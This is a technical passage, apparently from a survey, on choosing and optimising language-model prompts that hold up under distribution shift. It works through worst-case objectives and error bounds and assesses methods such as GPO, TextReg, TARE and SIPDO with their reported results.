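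Madras and colleagues used a variant of this formula to tune prompts for detecting hate speech with Gemini 2.0 Flash, using 150 to 300 labelled examples. Their search minimised the bound instead of the observed error. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" had the lowest bound, a maximum error of 46.8% at 90% confidence, and its test error was 11.2%. A long prompt tuned only for accuracy had a test error of 14.1%, but its bound was 163%, which is uninformative because error can't exceed 100%. The researchers suggest that favouring likely prompts may reduce overfitting, though the confidence intervals for all the test errors overlap.

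Earlier bounds by Akinwande and colleagues (2023) came within a few points of the true error, but on image-classification tasks with far more data. With a few hundred examples, an ordinary held-out test is much more informative about the one instruction the developer intends to use.

The bounds of Madras and colleagues assume that the labelled examples and all future inputs come from the same distribution, so they do not cover shifted data. A low bound for an instruction tuned on Yelp reviews would apply only to more Yelp reviews. The extension by Zollo and colleagues can cover some shifts, but only with a sample of inputs from the target distribution. They see no clear way to give a useful guarantee when the target can differ arbitrarily and the developer has no data from it.

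## Choosing a worst-case objective

A developer who can measure several kinds of worst case must choose which one to use when picking an instruction. Under some worst-case objectives, the best instruction is always the one with the highest average accuracy, so using them adds computation without changing the result. Whether an objective can change the choice depends on what it allows to vary and how the developer scores the answers.

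### An adversary with a limited budget

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) works like a game in which the developer picks an instruction, and an imaginary adversary then picks the mix of data from the ambiguity set on which that instruction scores worst.

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace DRO to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a seller who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. They place DRO between two other approaches. If the set of distributions considered contains only the observed one, DRO optimises the average. If the set contains every possible distribution, the worst case can put all the weight on a single input. Any instruction that fails on even one input then has a worst-case accuracy of zero, so the objective doesn't separate good instructions from bad ones.

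Most practical sets lie between these extremes and contain every distribution within a fixed distance, or radius, of the observed one. One family of distances, the f-divergences, depends on the factor by which each item's probability changes:

$$D_f(Q\|P)=\sum_i P(i)\,f\!\left(\frac{Q(i)}{P(i)}\right)$$

$P(i)$ is the probability of item $i$ in the observed data ($1/n$ for each of $n$ validation examples), and $Q(i)$ is its probability after the adversary reweights the data. The function $f$ is convex with $f(1)=0$, so the distance is zero if no weight changes. $f(s)=(s-1)^2$ gives the chi-squared divergence, and $f(s)=\tfrac12|s-1|$ gives total variation, which is the share of probability that moves. The most common choice, $f(s)=s\ln s$, gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Li and colleagues used to compare label proportions.

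Here the KL divergence is the average, over the adversary's data, of the logarithm of the factor by which each item's weight changed. If the adversary drops half the items and doubles the weight of the rest, the KL divergence is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring brings back the average

Suppose an instruction has accuracy $a$, every answer scores 1 or 0, and the adversary may choose any distribution within a KL distance of $\varepsilon$. The worst accuracy follows in four steps:

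1. The adversary wants more weight on the wrong answers. How it divides that weight among them doesn't affect the score, and an even split uses the least of its budget because $f$ is convex. The same applies to the right answers.
2. The adversary therefore has only one number to choose, the new accuracy $q$. The weight of each right answer changes by a factor of $q/a$, and that of each wrong answer by $(1-q)/(1-a)$.
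3. The adversary lowers $q$ until it has used the whole budget. The worst accuracy is the smaller solution $q$ of

$$q\ln\frac{q}{a}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-a}=\varepsilon$$

4. For a fixed $q$ below $a$, the left side grows as $a$ grows, at a rate of $(a-q)/(a(1-a))$. If a second instruction is more accurate, the first one's worst accuracy is out of the adversary's reach, so the second one's worst accuracy must be higher.

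This objective therefore ranks instructions exactly as average accuracy does. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the figures are:

| Average accuracy | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst accuracy in the KL ball | 28% | 38% | 49% | 60% | 74% | 83% |

At 90% accuracy and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the adversary counts each wrong answer about 2.6 times and each right answer about 0.83 times. Worst-case accuracy is lower than average accuracy, but instructions keep the same order under both, except that some tie at zero. An instruction's worst-case accuracy is zero once $\varepsilon$ reaches $-\ln(1-a)$, because the adversary can then drop every right answer. This affects instructions with an accuracy below 9.5% at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and below 63% at $\varepsilon=1$.

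Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved the related result for trained classifiers and for every f-divergence. Unless the worst-case error is already 100%, one classifier has a lower worst-case error than another exactly when its ordinary error is lower. This holds for both the whole population and a finite sample. They point out that choosing training settings by this worst-case error therefore gives the settings that minimise ordinary error. Choosing an instruction from a list is the same kind of decision. Li's stated objective for DRO-InstructZero combines a KL ball with right-or-wrong scoring, so taken literally it would rank instructions by average accuracy, although the algorithm itself reweights whole tasks.

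The result holds because the average of a right-or-wrong score determines its whole distribution, so a worst-case measure can depend only on that average. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (Holland, 2024) shows that the option with the lowest average error is also optimal by many other measures, including quantiles and an exponentially weighted average called tilted risk. Choosing for low variance is dangerous because an instruction that is right 5% of the time has the same variance as one that is right 95% of the time. Holland shows that minimising measures of this kind can select the least accurate option.

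### Scores with more than two values

Graded scores, such as ratings of helpfulness, can change the choice because two instructions with the same average can have different spreads. Right-or-wrong questions also yield graded scores if the model's answers vary between runs and the developer records the share of correct runs.

*Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) uses this effect in classifiers that pick one of several models at random for each prediction. Their example carries over to instructions. Suppose two instructions each average 90% over five runs per question. The first fails on the same tenth of the questions in every run, while the second fails on half the questions in one run out of five. Accuracy on the worst tenth of the questions is zero for the first instruction and 80% for the second. Their worst accuracies in a KL ball of radius 0.1 around the questions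 are 74% and 86% respectively. Zhai and colleagues prove that a randomised classifier's tail average is never worse than that of a deterministic classifier with the same overall average.

A developer might instead score each answer by the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct one. This can change the choice without making accuracy more robust. Hu and colleagues show that training against an adversary who reweights single examples amounts to ordinary training with a steeper penalty for large errors, which makes the result sensitive to outliers. In their 12 tests with simple linear classifiers, the adversarial method had higher average error than ordinary training every time, and higher worst-case error under shifts between groups in nine.

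Log-probabilities also have no lower limit, so a few items can dominate a tail average. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) proves that, when extreme losses are common enough, replacing a single example can change which of two options has the better tail average. Scores bounded between 0 and 1 avoid such extremes.

### Reweighting whole groups

Hu and colleagues propose an adversary who can change the shares of whole groups but not the mix of examples within them. If group $g$ has share $p_g$ of the data and accuracy $a_g$, and the adversary multiplies its share by $w_g$, the worst accuracy is

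$$\min_{w}\ \sum_g p_g w_g a_g\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_g p_g w_g=1,\quad w_g\ge 0,\quad \sum_g p_g f(w_g)\le\varepsilon$$

For KL, the adversary does best with $w_g$ proportional to $e^{-a_g/\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is set to use the whole budget. Group accuracies can take any value between 0 and 1, so this objective doesn't reduce to the average.

Instructions A and B, which score 95%, 90% and 55% and 80%, 78% and 76% on three equal groups of reviews, show the difference:

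| | Average | Reweighting items, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | Reweighting groups, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction A | 80% | 60% | 72% | 55% |
| Instruction B | 78% | 58% | 77% | 76% |

Under A, the adversary raises the third group's share from 33% to 55%. Under B, it can lower accuracy only slightly, because accuracy is so similar across groups. The choice switches from A to B at a radius of only about 0.007, where the adversary can raise the third group's share under A to 39%. At a radius of about 1.1 ($\ln 3$) or more, the adversary can put all the weight on one group, so the objective becomes worst-group accuracy.

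With the chi-squared divergence and a small radius, the group objective has a form simple enough to calculate by hand:

$$\text{worst accuracy}=\text{average accuracy}-\sqrt{\varepsilon}\times\text{standard deviation of the group accuracies}$$

The standard deviation of accuracy across groups, weighted by group size, is 17.8 points for A and 1.6 for B. At a radius of 0.1, worst-case accuracy is 74.4% for A and 77.5% for B. A's worst-case accuracy is higher than under KL because the same radius allows a smaller shift here.

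A tail average over groups also favours B. The average accuracy of the two lowest groups is the worst accuracy an adversary can cause when it can give no group more than half the data. This limit may be easier to explain to a colleague than a KL radius. If nobody has labelled the groups, a tail average over single items still bounds each group's loss. *Just Train Twice* explains that the average loss on the worst share of the data limits the loss of any group of at least that size. For right-or-wrong answers and groups that each make up a third of the data, a group's error can be at most three times the overall error. This guarantees at least 40% accuracy in every group for A and 34% for B. Both bounds are correct, but they favour A even though its worst group is 21 points below B's.

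Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, replace the limit with a charge for moving weight away from equal shares. Their method trains a model on several tasks, but the objective works just as well for choosing an instruction. With $K$ tasks and task weights $z_k$ that sum to 1, it is

$$\min_{z}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k a_k+\frac{c}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|z_k-\frac1K\right|$$

The adversary incurs a penalty of $c$ for each unit of weight it moves, so it moves weight only between tasks whose accuracies differ by more than $c$. This objective suits a developer who can more easily state a tolerable gap in accuracy than a plausible shift. With the three groups of reviews as the tasks, A scores higher on this objective only if the developer tolerates gaps of more than about 34 points.

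### Inputs that the sample lacks

Reweighting three-object puzzles can't produce a seven-object one, because a probability of zero stays zero whatever it is multiplied by. Grouping the examples doesn't help, because the adversary can raise only the shares of groups that are in the sample.

*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) calls this a well-known shortcoming of distances such as KL. Some other f-divergences have nearly the opposite problem, because they let the adversary move a certain amount of probability to any input. If it can move a share $r$ of the data, it moves that share from inputs on which the instruction succeeds to one on which it fails, and accuracy falls from $a$ to $a-r$. Worst-case accuracy then again ranks instructions by their average accuracy.

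A Wasserstein set takes account of how different the new inputs are. Kuhn and colleagues compare the two distributions to piles of sand. Moving sand costs the amount moved times the distance, and the Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest way to turn one pile into the other:

$$W(P,Q)=\min_{\text{plans}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[d(z,z')\big]$$

Here $z$ is an observed input, $z'$ is the input that replaces it, and $d$ is the distance between them. Suppose the distance between two puzzles is the difference in their number of objects. With a budget of 0.4, the adversary could replace 10% of the three-object puzzles with seven-object ones, or 20% with five-object ones. The adversary can use inputs outside the observed data, which *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) describes as a key difference from sets based on KL.

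Wasserstein sets can change which instruction is chosen even when answers are scored only as right or wrong. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) proves that minimising worst-case error over such a set is the same as maximising a tail average of each example's distance from being misclassified. Suppose one instruction answers 80% of questions correctly but fails on any of them after a one-word change, while another answers 78% correctly and fails on those only after four one-word changes. If the adversary can change an average of 0.1 words per question, the first instruction's accuracy falls to 70% and the second's to 75.5%.

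These sets are hard to use with language models. The developer needs a measure of distance that reflects meaning, because a one-word edit can change the right answer. The calculation also requires the accuracy on the new inputs, which nobody can work out from the old ones, so someone has to write the seven-object puzzles, solve them and run the model on them. The puzzles are then part of the sample, and the developer can treat them as another group.

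### Choosing the groups and the radius

The group objective assumes that only the shares of the groups will change. Hu and colleagues suggest grouping examples by label, by a finer category within a label, or by time and place of collection, because examples from the same situation are likely to become more or less common together. For reviews, product category and language are natural choices. If a category starts to include an unfamiliar kind of product, the data within that group have changed and the calculation no longer applies.

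Broad groups can hide a weakness in one part of the data. Very narrow groups make the measured accuracies noisy, and with only one item per group, the objective just ranks instructions by their average accuracy. A sensible choice is the broadest groups whose shares of the data could plausibly change separately.

The radius can come from statistics if the only concern is that the sample may not reflect the true shares. For $n$ randomly sampled items in $m$ groups, *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) gives the rule

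$$\varepsilon=\frac{f''(1)}{2n}\,\chi^2_{m-1,\,1-\eta}$$

where the last term is a quantile of the chi-squared distribution, $1-\eta$ is the confidence level, and $f''(1)$ is 1 for KL. With 150 reviews in three groups and 95% confidence, the radius is 0.020, which is enough to favour B. With more than about 400 reviews, it falls below 0.0075 and A is soon ahead again. The rule treats the group accuracies as known, so it leaves out the noise in those.

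This radius shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, but a real shift after release doesn't, so Hu and colleagues keep the radius fixed. Past data can suggest a value. If household goods usually make up a third of the reviews but half of them in December, with the other two groups splitting the rest evenly, the December mix is at a KL distance of about 0.06 from the usual one. A radius of 0.06 covers that shift, as well as equally large shifts towards restaurants or films.

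For a short list of instructions, the developer can instead calculate each one's worst-case accuracy at a range of radii and see where the best instruction changes. The exact radius matters only if this happens near the size of shift the developer expects.

### The cost in average accuracy

Hu and colleagues also measured what the group objective costs. In the same 12 tests, they trained linear classifiers to minimise either average error or worst-case error over group shifts, with a KL radius of 0.5. The group objective raised average error by 5.6 points on average and lowered worst-case error by 7.7. The trade-off varied widely, as these four tests show:

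| Dataset and groups | Average error, ordinary training | Average error, group objective | Worst-case error, ordinary training | Worst-case error, group objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, by label | 6.1% | 6.0% | 7.6% | 6.5% |
| Adult, by label | 15.3% | 18.7% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
| Satimage, by label | 25.2% | 32.2% | 39.5% | 39.6% |
| Letter, by finer category | 17.5% | 34.2% | 52.1% | 43.0% |

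On Adult, the developer gives up 3.4 points of average accuracy for an 11-point improvement in the worst case. On Satimage, the group objective lowers average accuracy by 7 points without improving the worst case. When Ramesh and colleagues trained a language model on nine tasks, putting more emphasis on the worst task also lowered average accuracy. A developer choosing between finished instructions can calculate the trade-off beforehand. Choosing B over A lowers average accuracy by 2 points and raises worst-group accuracy by 21.

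Average accuracy is the better target if later data will have about the same mix of groups as the sample and every error does about the same harm. In that case, A makes 200 errors in 1,000 reviews and B makes 220. The average is also safer when the groups are too small for the lowest group score to be reliable.

If the developer knows how the mix will change, they don't need a worst-case objective. With the December shares, A's expected accuracy is 73.75% and B's is 77.5%, so the developer can use B in December and A for the rest of the year.

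Kuhn and colleagues support the worst-case approach with evidence that many people prefer known odds to unknown ones, even when the unknown odds could be better. But this preference doesn't determine how much average accuracy a developer should give up. It may be easier to justify setting a minimum accuracy for every group, then choosing the instruction with the highest average among those that meet it. The developer would choose A with a minimum of 50% and B with a minimum of 60%.

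## Searching for an instruction that transfers

A worst-case objective selects only from the instructions that a search produces, and an ordinary search may produce none that work well on both source and target. Four methods published between 2023 and 2026 change the search. One needs unlabelled inputs from the target, and the other three use only source data.

### With unlabelled target inputs

A service that is already running collects target inputs for free, but labelling them takes time and money. Li and colleagues designed Generalized Prompt Optimization (GPO) for this situation. It has three steps:

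1. GPO divides the labelled source examples into $K$ portions and has a model infer one instruction from each, as APE does.
2. The model answers every target input under each of the $K$ instructions. The most common answer becomes the label, and GPO keeps the input only if enough of the instructions agree on it.
3. GPO repeats some of the remaining target examples until there are as many of them as source examples, then runs APE on both sets together.

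The experiments used $K = 6$ instructions. At least five had to agree on the answer for reviews and commonsense questions, but two were enough for DROP, where answers are free text. Labelling 72 target inputs this way takes 432 short calls to the model.

The developer can then use the single best instruction, or run all six on every future input and take the most common answer, which requires six times as many model calls. The table gives scores on the target for both options with gpt-3.5-turbo-0301. In the "Inputs only" control, the instruction-writing model receives some target inputs without labels.

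| Target | Instructions in use | APE | Inputs only | GPO | Tuned on true target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipkart | One | 78.4 | 80.3 | 80.5 | 85.1 |
| | Six | 81.3 | 80.7 | 84.5 | 87.2 |
| OpenbookQA | One | 71.2 | 77.5 | 78.7 | 80.1 |
| | Six | 74.8 | 79.2 | 79.7 | 80.8 |
| DROP, text spans | One | 20.1 | 16.1 | 27.7 | 63.1 |
| | Six | 18.2 | 17.7 | 26.7 | 63.7 |

GPO beat APE in every row, and scores on the source hardly changed. But with one instruction, the control achieved 1.9 of GPO's 2.1-point gain on Flipkart and 6.3 of its 7.5-point gain on OpenbookQA. Most of the gain in these two cases came from access to the new inputs, which requires no voting. On Flipkart, the voted labels made a clear difference only when all six instructions were used.

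On Flipkart, a single GPO instruction scored about the same as the plain instruction described earlier (80.0) and lower than the rewritten version of that plain instruction (83.3). The printed instruction tuned on Yelp mentions dining, shopping and service, while GPO's drops these details and is almost word for word the same as the plain one. On reviews, then, GPO seems mainly to have removed what tuning on Yelp had added. It did much more than that on OpenbookQA, since the two plain versions scored only 60.0 and 64.0 there.

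GPO also made the search more reliable with GPT-4. Its instructions averaged 85.3 on Flipkart, about 8 points more than the Yelp-tuned ones, and their scores varied by 2.7 points between runs instead of 13.7. With Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, the average rose from 38.4 to 63.5, but scores still varied by 15.6 points between runs.

### When all the voters make the same mistake

Requiring agreement raised the share of correct labels from 81.9% to 94.2% on Flipkart and from 69.8% to 84.3% on OpenbookQA, but only from 3.6% to 3.7% on the DROP text spans. All six instructions for the text spans came from questions with numerical answers, so they probably all asked for a number, and a vote can expose only mistakes that differ between the instructions.

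A tenth of a point in label accuracy is not a plausible cause of the rise from 20.6 without the agreement rule to 27.7 with it, although Li and colleagues argue that even a small improvement can raise performance a lot when label accuracy is low. The score of 27.7 varied by 12.0 points over five runs. If 12.0 is a standard deviation, GPO's 7.6-point gain over APE is about 1.4 standard errors, and one or two lucky runs could explain it. The human-written instruction scored 37.1 on the same questions.

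In a further test, the researchers deliberately mislabeled 0%, 50% or 90% of the target examples. Target performance generally fell as the share of wrong labels rose. A developer can check for wrong labels by reading a few of the voted labels, and ten would have been enough on DROP.

The agreement rule also tends to remove the hardest target inputs from the search, because the inputs on which the instructions agree are likely to be ones they already handle. This may be why removing the rule slightly raised the single-instruction score on Flipkart, from 80.5 to 81.5, although that difference could be due to chance.

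*Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) describes GPO as improving worst-group performance, but GPO's objective is an average over an equal mixture:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Acc}(v;P)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Acc}(v;\hat Q)$$

where $\hat Q$ is the set of target inputs that passed the vote, with their voted labels. Like any average, it can hide a low score on one group. The lower of the two group scores did rise in the experiments, from 78.4 to 79.1 for reviews and from 71.2 to 76.7 for commonsense questions, but nothing in the method ensures that it will.

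The case for GPO also depends on how hard labels are to get. The target-tuned instructions, which used true labels for the same number of Flipkart reviews (72), scored 4.6 points higher than GPO's single instruction. One person could probably label 72 reviews in an hour or two. GPO makes more sense where labelling needs a specialist, or where new targets arrive too often for anyone to label them in time.

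### With source data only: TextReg

GPO can't help with a target whose inputs nobody has seen. For that case, Fu and colleagues try to keep the search from writing rules that suit only the source. Their method, TextReg, starts from a measure of how much of a prompt $v$ goes on narrow rules:

$$I(v)=|v|\times\Big(1-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}s(r_i)\Big)$$

$|v|$ is the prompt's length in tokens, $r_1,\dots,r_k$ are its rules, and $s(r_i)$ is the average relevance of rule $r_i$ to the inputs, from 0 to 1. The second factor measures how narrow the rules are. In the earlier example of counting objects, one rule was to list every item before giving the total, and the other was to count tomatoes as vegetables. If the first is relevant to every input and the second to one in fifty, the measure for a 40-token prompt is 40 × 0.49, or about 20. Deleting the tomato rule reduces it to zero.

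The formula has an odd consequence. A prompt whose rules are all relevant to every input scores zero however long it is, and adding a short, empty rule such as "read the question carefully" to a prompt with narrow rules usually lowers its score. Relevance is not the same as usefulness. This does less damage than it might, because TextReg never calculates the formula and uses it only as a guide for three stages:

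1. GPT-4o criticises the model's answers, as in TextGrad, then sorts each criticism into a general rule, a patch for one case or a matter of style. TextReg discards the last two kinds. It also keeps a list of the rules it has accepted, with a count for each, and GPT-4o is more willing to accept a rule that has come up before.
2. After each rewrite, TextReg compares the new prompt with the old one. If the prompt has grown by more than 20%, TextReg asks for a shorter version. If GPT-4o judges that the rules have become narrower, it asks for broader ones.
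3. GPT-4o rewrites the prompt to meet both the criticism and any request to shorten or broaden it. If they conflict, fixing the error takes priority.

TextReg counts length exactly, but it relies on GPT-4o to judge whether the last edit made the rules narrower, broader or neither. The researchers instruct GPT-4o to treat a new rule as a patch unless there is clear evidence otherwise. They did not check its judgements against data, for example by taking 100 inputs and marking which rules apply to each. The experiments can therefore show that the procedure helps, but not that narrow rules caused the original problem.

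### How much TextReg gains, and from what

The setup is the one described earlier, with prompts tuned on Qwen2.5-7B and tested on four other small models and on harder or different datasets. The table gives TextReg's gain in percentage points over TextGrad and over the plain step-by-step instruction:

| Model | Gain over | Logic, 5 | Logic, 7 | Tracking, 5 | Tracking, 7 | SVAMP | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
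| Qwen2-7B | TextGrad | +4.0 | +1.2 | +7.2 | +6.0 | +0.8 | +0.7 |
| | Plain | +3.7 | +0.4 | +3.4 | +5.2 | +0.3 | +1.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | TextGrad | +11.2 | +10.9 | +8.4 | +10.3 | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| | Plain | +0.7 | +3.2 | +18.7 | +11.8 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TextGrad | +1.3 | +0.6 | +10.0 | +9.9 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| | Plain | +1.4 | +0.6 | +20.9 | +28.1 | 0.0 | +0.7 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | TextGrad | +11.8 | +8.8 | +10.5 | −0.6 | +7.9 | +7.9 |
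| | Plain | +0.9 | +4.7 | +4.5 | +3.1 | −1.9 | −2.3 |

TextReg beat TextGrad in 23 of the 24 comparisons and the plain instruction in 21, a much better record than either older optimiser had. The size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline. With Phi-3.5 on five-object logic puzzles, TextReg scored 11.8 points above TextGrad but only 0.9 above the plain instruction, because TextGrad had lowered accuracy so much. Nearly all the large gains over the plain instruction were on the tracking puzzles with the two Llama models.

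TextReg also makes about twice as many calls to GPT-4o as TextGrad, 174 per run against 84. To see whether the extra calls explain the gain, Fu and colleagues gave TextGrad 180 calls by having it write eight versions of each rewrite and pick the one that best followed the criticism. They also tested two simpler ways of controlling the prompt: a penalty on its length, and DLPO, an optimiser with fixed instructions to simplify. These are the accuracies averaged over the four models:

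| Method | Logic, 5 | Logic, 7 | Tracking, 5 | Tracking, 7 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 55.2 | 49.3 | 56.5 | 52.0 | 53.3 |
| TextGrad | 49.8 | 46.1 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 53.3 |
| TextGrad with length penalty | 54.8 | 48.5 | 60.2 | 58.6 | 55.5 |
| DLPO | 54.8 | 47.4 | 67.9 | 61.3 | 57.9 |
| TextGrad, best of eight | 54.9 | 50.1 | 63.0 | 63.6 | 57.9 |
| TextReg | 56.9 | 51.5 | 68.4 | 64.1 | 60.2 |

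TextReg still comes first on all four datasets, but its average lead over TextGrad falls from 7.0 points to 2.3 when both make a similar number of calls. Picking the best of several rewrites, without considering rules, can therefore achieve two thirds of the advantage. The length penalty closes about a third of the gap. REVOLVE's final prompts were shorter than TextReg's (131 tokens against 160) but did worse on seven-object puzzles, so brevity alone doesn't explain TextReg's lead.

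Some of the remaining advantage probably comes from instructions that better tolerate a change of model. When tested with Llama-3 on seven-object tracking puzzles, TextReg led TextGrad by 10.3 points if both had tuned their instructions on Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 3.2 if both had tuned them on Llama-3 itself. The lead is also smaller on a stronger model. With Qwen2.5-32B, TextReg scored 88.0% on seven-object logic puzzles and TextGrad 85.8%, and TextReg led by 1.0 to 1.5 points on the other three sets of puzzles.

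On the source tasks, TextReg's prompts scored 91.5% on three-object logic puzzles and 86.0% on tracking puzzles, compared with 92.2% and 89.8% for TextGrad's. A developer who expects no shift would therefore lose a little accuracy by using TextReg. TextReg also costs little to run, at $0.98 of GPT-4o use per run compared with $0.63 for TextGrad.

Breadth may be only part of what makes a rule transfer. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) analysed the edits that several optimisers made across models and benchmarks, and attributed failures to systematic mismatches between the type of edit and the task. The analysis is observational, so it can't establish that a given edit caused a failure. If its explanation is right, though, a rule can be relevant to every input and still be bad advice for some tasks.

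### Searching for tolerance to paraphrase: TARE

TextReg never rewords an instruction to see whether it still works. Wan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Magic Words*, build this check into the search with a method called TARE. They call an instruction sharp if a slight paraphrase can make its error much higher, and they minimise the error under the worst paraphrase:

$$L_S(v)=\max_{v'\in B(v,\rho)}L(v')$$

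$L$ is the average error on the training examples, and $B(v,\rho)$ is the set of instructions within semantic distance $\rho$ of $v$. With right-or-wrong scoring, this is 1 minus worst-wording accuracy, so TARE aims directly at one of the four worst-case quantities. The idea comes from sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains neural networks so that small changes to their weights do little harm.

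The definition needs a measure of distance between two texts. *Beyond Magic Words* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, suggests counting edited words or comparing numerical representations of the texts. The conference version leaves the decision to a language model. The printed request to that model is for minor changes that preserve the intent. It gives no value for $\rho$, so we cannot say how large a rewording the finished instruction should withstand.

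Each step of the search goes as follows:

1. A model writes three paraphrases of the current instruction. TARE scores them on three training examples and keeps the worst.
2. The model sees the current instruction, the worst paraphrase, both scores and a criticism of the answers the paraphrase produced. It then proposes one improved instruction.
3. The model writes three paraphrases of the proposal and three new ones of the current instruction. TARE picks the instruction whose worst paraphrase scores higher.
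4. TARE accepts the change only if the new worst paraphrase does at least as well on the validation set as the old one.

Scoring nine paraphrases on three examples takes 27 answers per step, or 324 over the 12 steps, plus the validation checks. With only three examples, many paraphrases will tie. In the paper's illustration, the original instruction and its "worst" paraphrase score the same on all three, so the scores gave no evidence that the paraphrase was harmful.

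A more serious problem with the same illustration is that the paraphrase leaves out the original's instruction to think step by step. This changes how the model is told to work, so any loss of accuracy would not be a failure to tolerate rewording. The paraphrasing model is asked for versions that might perform worse, which invites such changes. The paper describes no separate check that the paraphrases keep the original meaning, like those used in the wording tests described earlier.

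A variant called ATARE first has a model sort the parts of the instruction into constraints (such as the answer format), advice on method, and style. It then changes the style freely and the constraints very little, because small changes to constraints often break the output. This makes the search more efficient, but it tests the fragile parts least, and someone who later edits the prompt may change the answer format more than the search did.

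Wan and colleagues tested five models from 2024 on GSM8K and three sets of puzzles, using either GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the paraphrases and proposals. Across the 40 combinations, TARE beat TextGrad by an average of 2.6 points and ATARE beat it by 3.6, and neither ever scored lower than TextGrad. The largest gain was 14.0 points, for ATARE with Llama-3-8B on tracking puzzles. Each puzzle test has 100 questions, so a typical gain is about three questions.

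These figures measure the accuracy of each finished instruction, in its original wording, on new questions from the dataset it was tuned on. They show that TARE finds better instructions than TextGrad, but they don't measure tolerance to paraphrasing or to shifted data. The paper nevertheless concludes that its prompts preserve accuracy under paraphrasing. Testing this would require running the kind of wording test described earlier on the finished instructions from both TARE and TextGrad.

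Accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers cut the number of paraphrases from three to one in either the first or the third step. With only one paraphrase, the worst is just a random one, so much of the gain may come from trying and validating more variants. However, the researchers never cut both numbers at once, so some worst-case selection always remained.

By contrast, *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) reports a worst case, but its method trains the model instead of searching for an instruction. Training on approximations of the most harmful paraphrases raises the worst-case win rate by 0.5 to 4 points over ordinary fine-tuning.

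### Inventing harder examples: SIPDO

A search that tests prompts only on three-object puzzles does not select for prompts that also work on seven-object ones. *SIPDO* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has a model write new questions with known answers, each harder than the last, usually over ten levels. When the current prompt fails on a question, a second model explains the error and edits the prompt. SIPDO then retests the edited prompt on every earlier question and sends any failures back for another edit, which guards against the regressions that tuning often causes.

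On six BIG-Bench reasoning tasks, SIPDO's prompts averaged 87.3% with GPT-4o-mini, versus 85.2% for PromptAgent, the best of the other methods. With GPT-4o the two were nearly equal, at 89.1% and 89.2%. Without the rising difficulty, SIPDO's averages fell to 66.1% and 73.7%, below those of a step-by-step instruction. The researchers also evaluated the prompts on real data after each round and, if accuracy was too low, refined them on the questions the model had missed. If any of those questions were also in the test set, the final scores are too high.

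The paper gives an upper limit on the error that any question generator could cause. This falls short of a worst-case guarantee because it assumes that invented questions are no harder than real ones, apart from a penalty that depends only on how common each answer is. Seven-object puzzles with the same mix of answers as three-object ones would incur no penalty, so the assumption treats them as no harder, even though SIPDO sets out to create this kind of difficulty. Yu and colleagues did not test the prompts on a shifted dataset, and they note that the repeated model calls can be slow and expensive.

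### What the optimisers learn from their examples

TextGrad and its successors treat a model's criticism like a gradient, the quantity a training program uses to adjust each weight of a neural network to reduce its error. If the comparison held, tuning a prompt on wrong answers would ruin it. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles about liars, and arithmetic with invented operations. They tuned prompts on 30 questions, once with the correct answers and once with every answer replaced by a deliberately wrong one.

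The wrong answers caused no significant loss of accuracy on any of the three datasets. Without a validation step, there were 30 runs of each kind, enough for a 79% chance of detecting a large effect (0.8 standard deviations). With validation, there were only five runs and a 12% chance of detecting an effect that size, so those results are weak evidence. Further training did not teach the model the wrong answers. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the training questions was about the same as after one.

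Melcer and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the optimiser mostly finds general advice, such as to reason step by step, keep within the length limit or avoid giving up too early, and rarely uses anything specific to one question. One result supports this: asking the model to improve the prompt without any examples raised accuracy significantly on the science and arithmetic questions. Feedback from examples worked better than this on arithmetic, and also on the logic puzzles when validation was not used. A prompt improved without data takes almost no resources to produce and would make a useful extra baseline in any transfer test.

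GPO's results with wrong labels conflict with those of Melcer and colleagues, but the two searches use labels differently. APE has to infer the task from the labelled examples, and GPO also uses the labels to choose among candidates. Melcer and colleagues started from a prompt that already stated the task and kept the answer format fixed. Wrong labels do more damage when the labels define the task.

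The findings also seem to conflict with the idea that optimisers overfit by collecting narrow rules. *STEVE* (2026) reports that repeated rounds on hard examples eventually lower accuracy, and TextGrad's prompts got worse on seven-object puzzles in the last few steps. But Melcer and colleagues looked for overfitting to the training questions, while Fu and colleagues measured losses on a different distribution, where a prompt can fail without overfitting to those questions.

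In one of the logic-puzzle prompts, a false rule raised test accuracy. These puzzles sometimes don't give enough information to tell whether a character is lying, and the correct answer is then "unknown". This is uncommon, and the model gave that answer too often. During tuning, feedback from a critic model wrongly treated one such puzzle as having a definite solution. The optimiser turned this into a forceful rule that the puzzles always have definite answers, so "unknown" must never be accepted prematurely. When the researchers tested the prompt's eight sections separately, the section with this rule had a clear effect.

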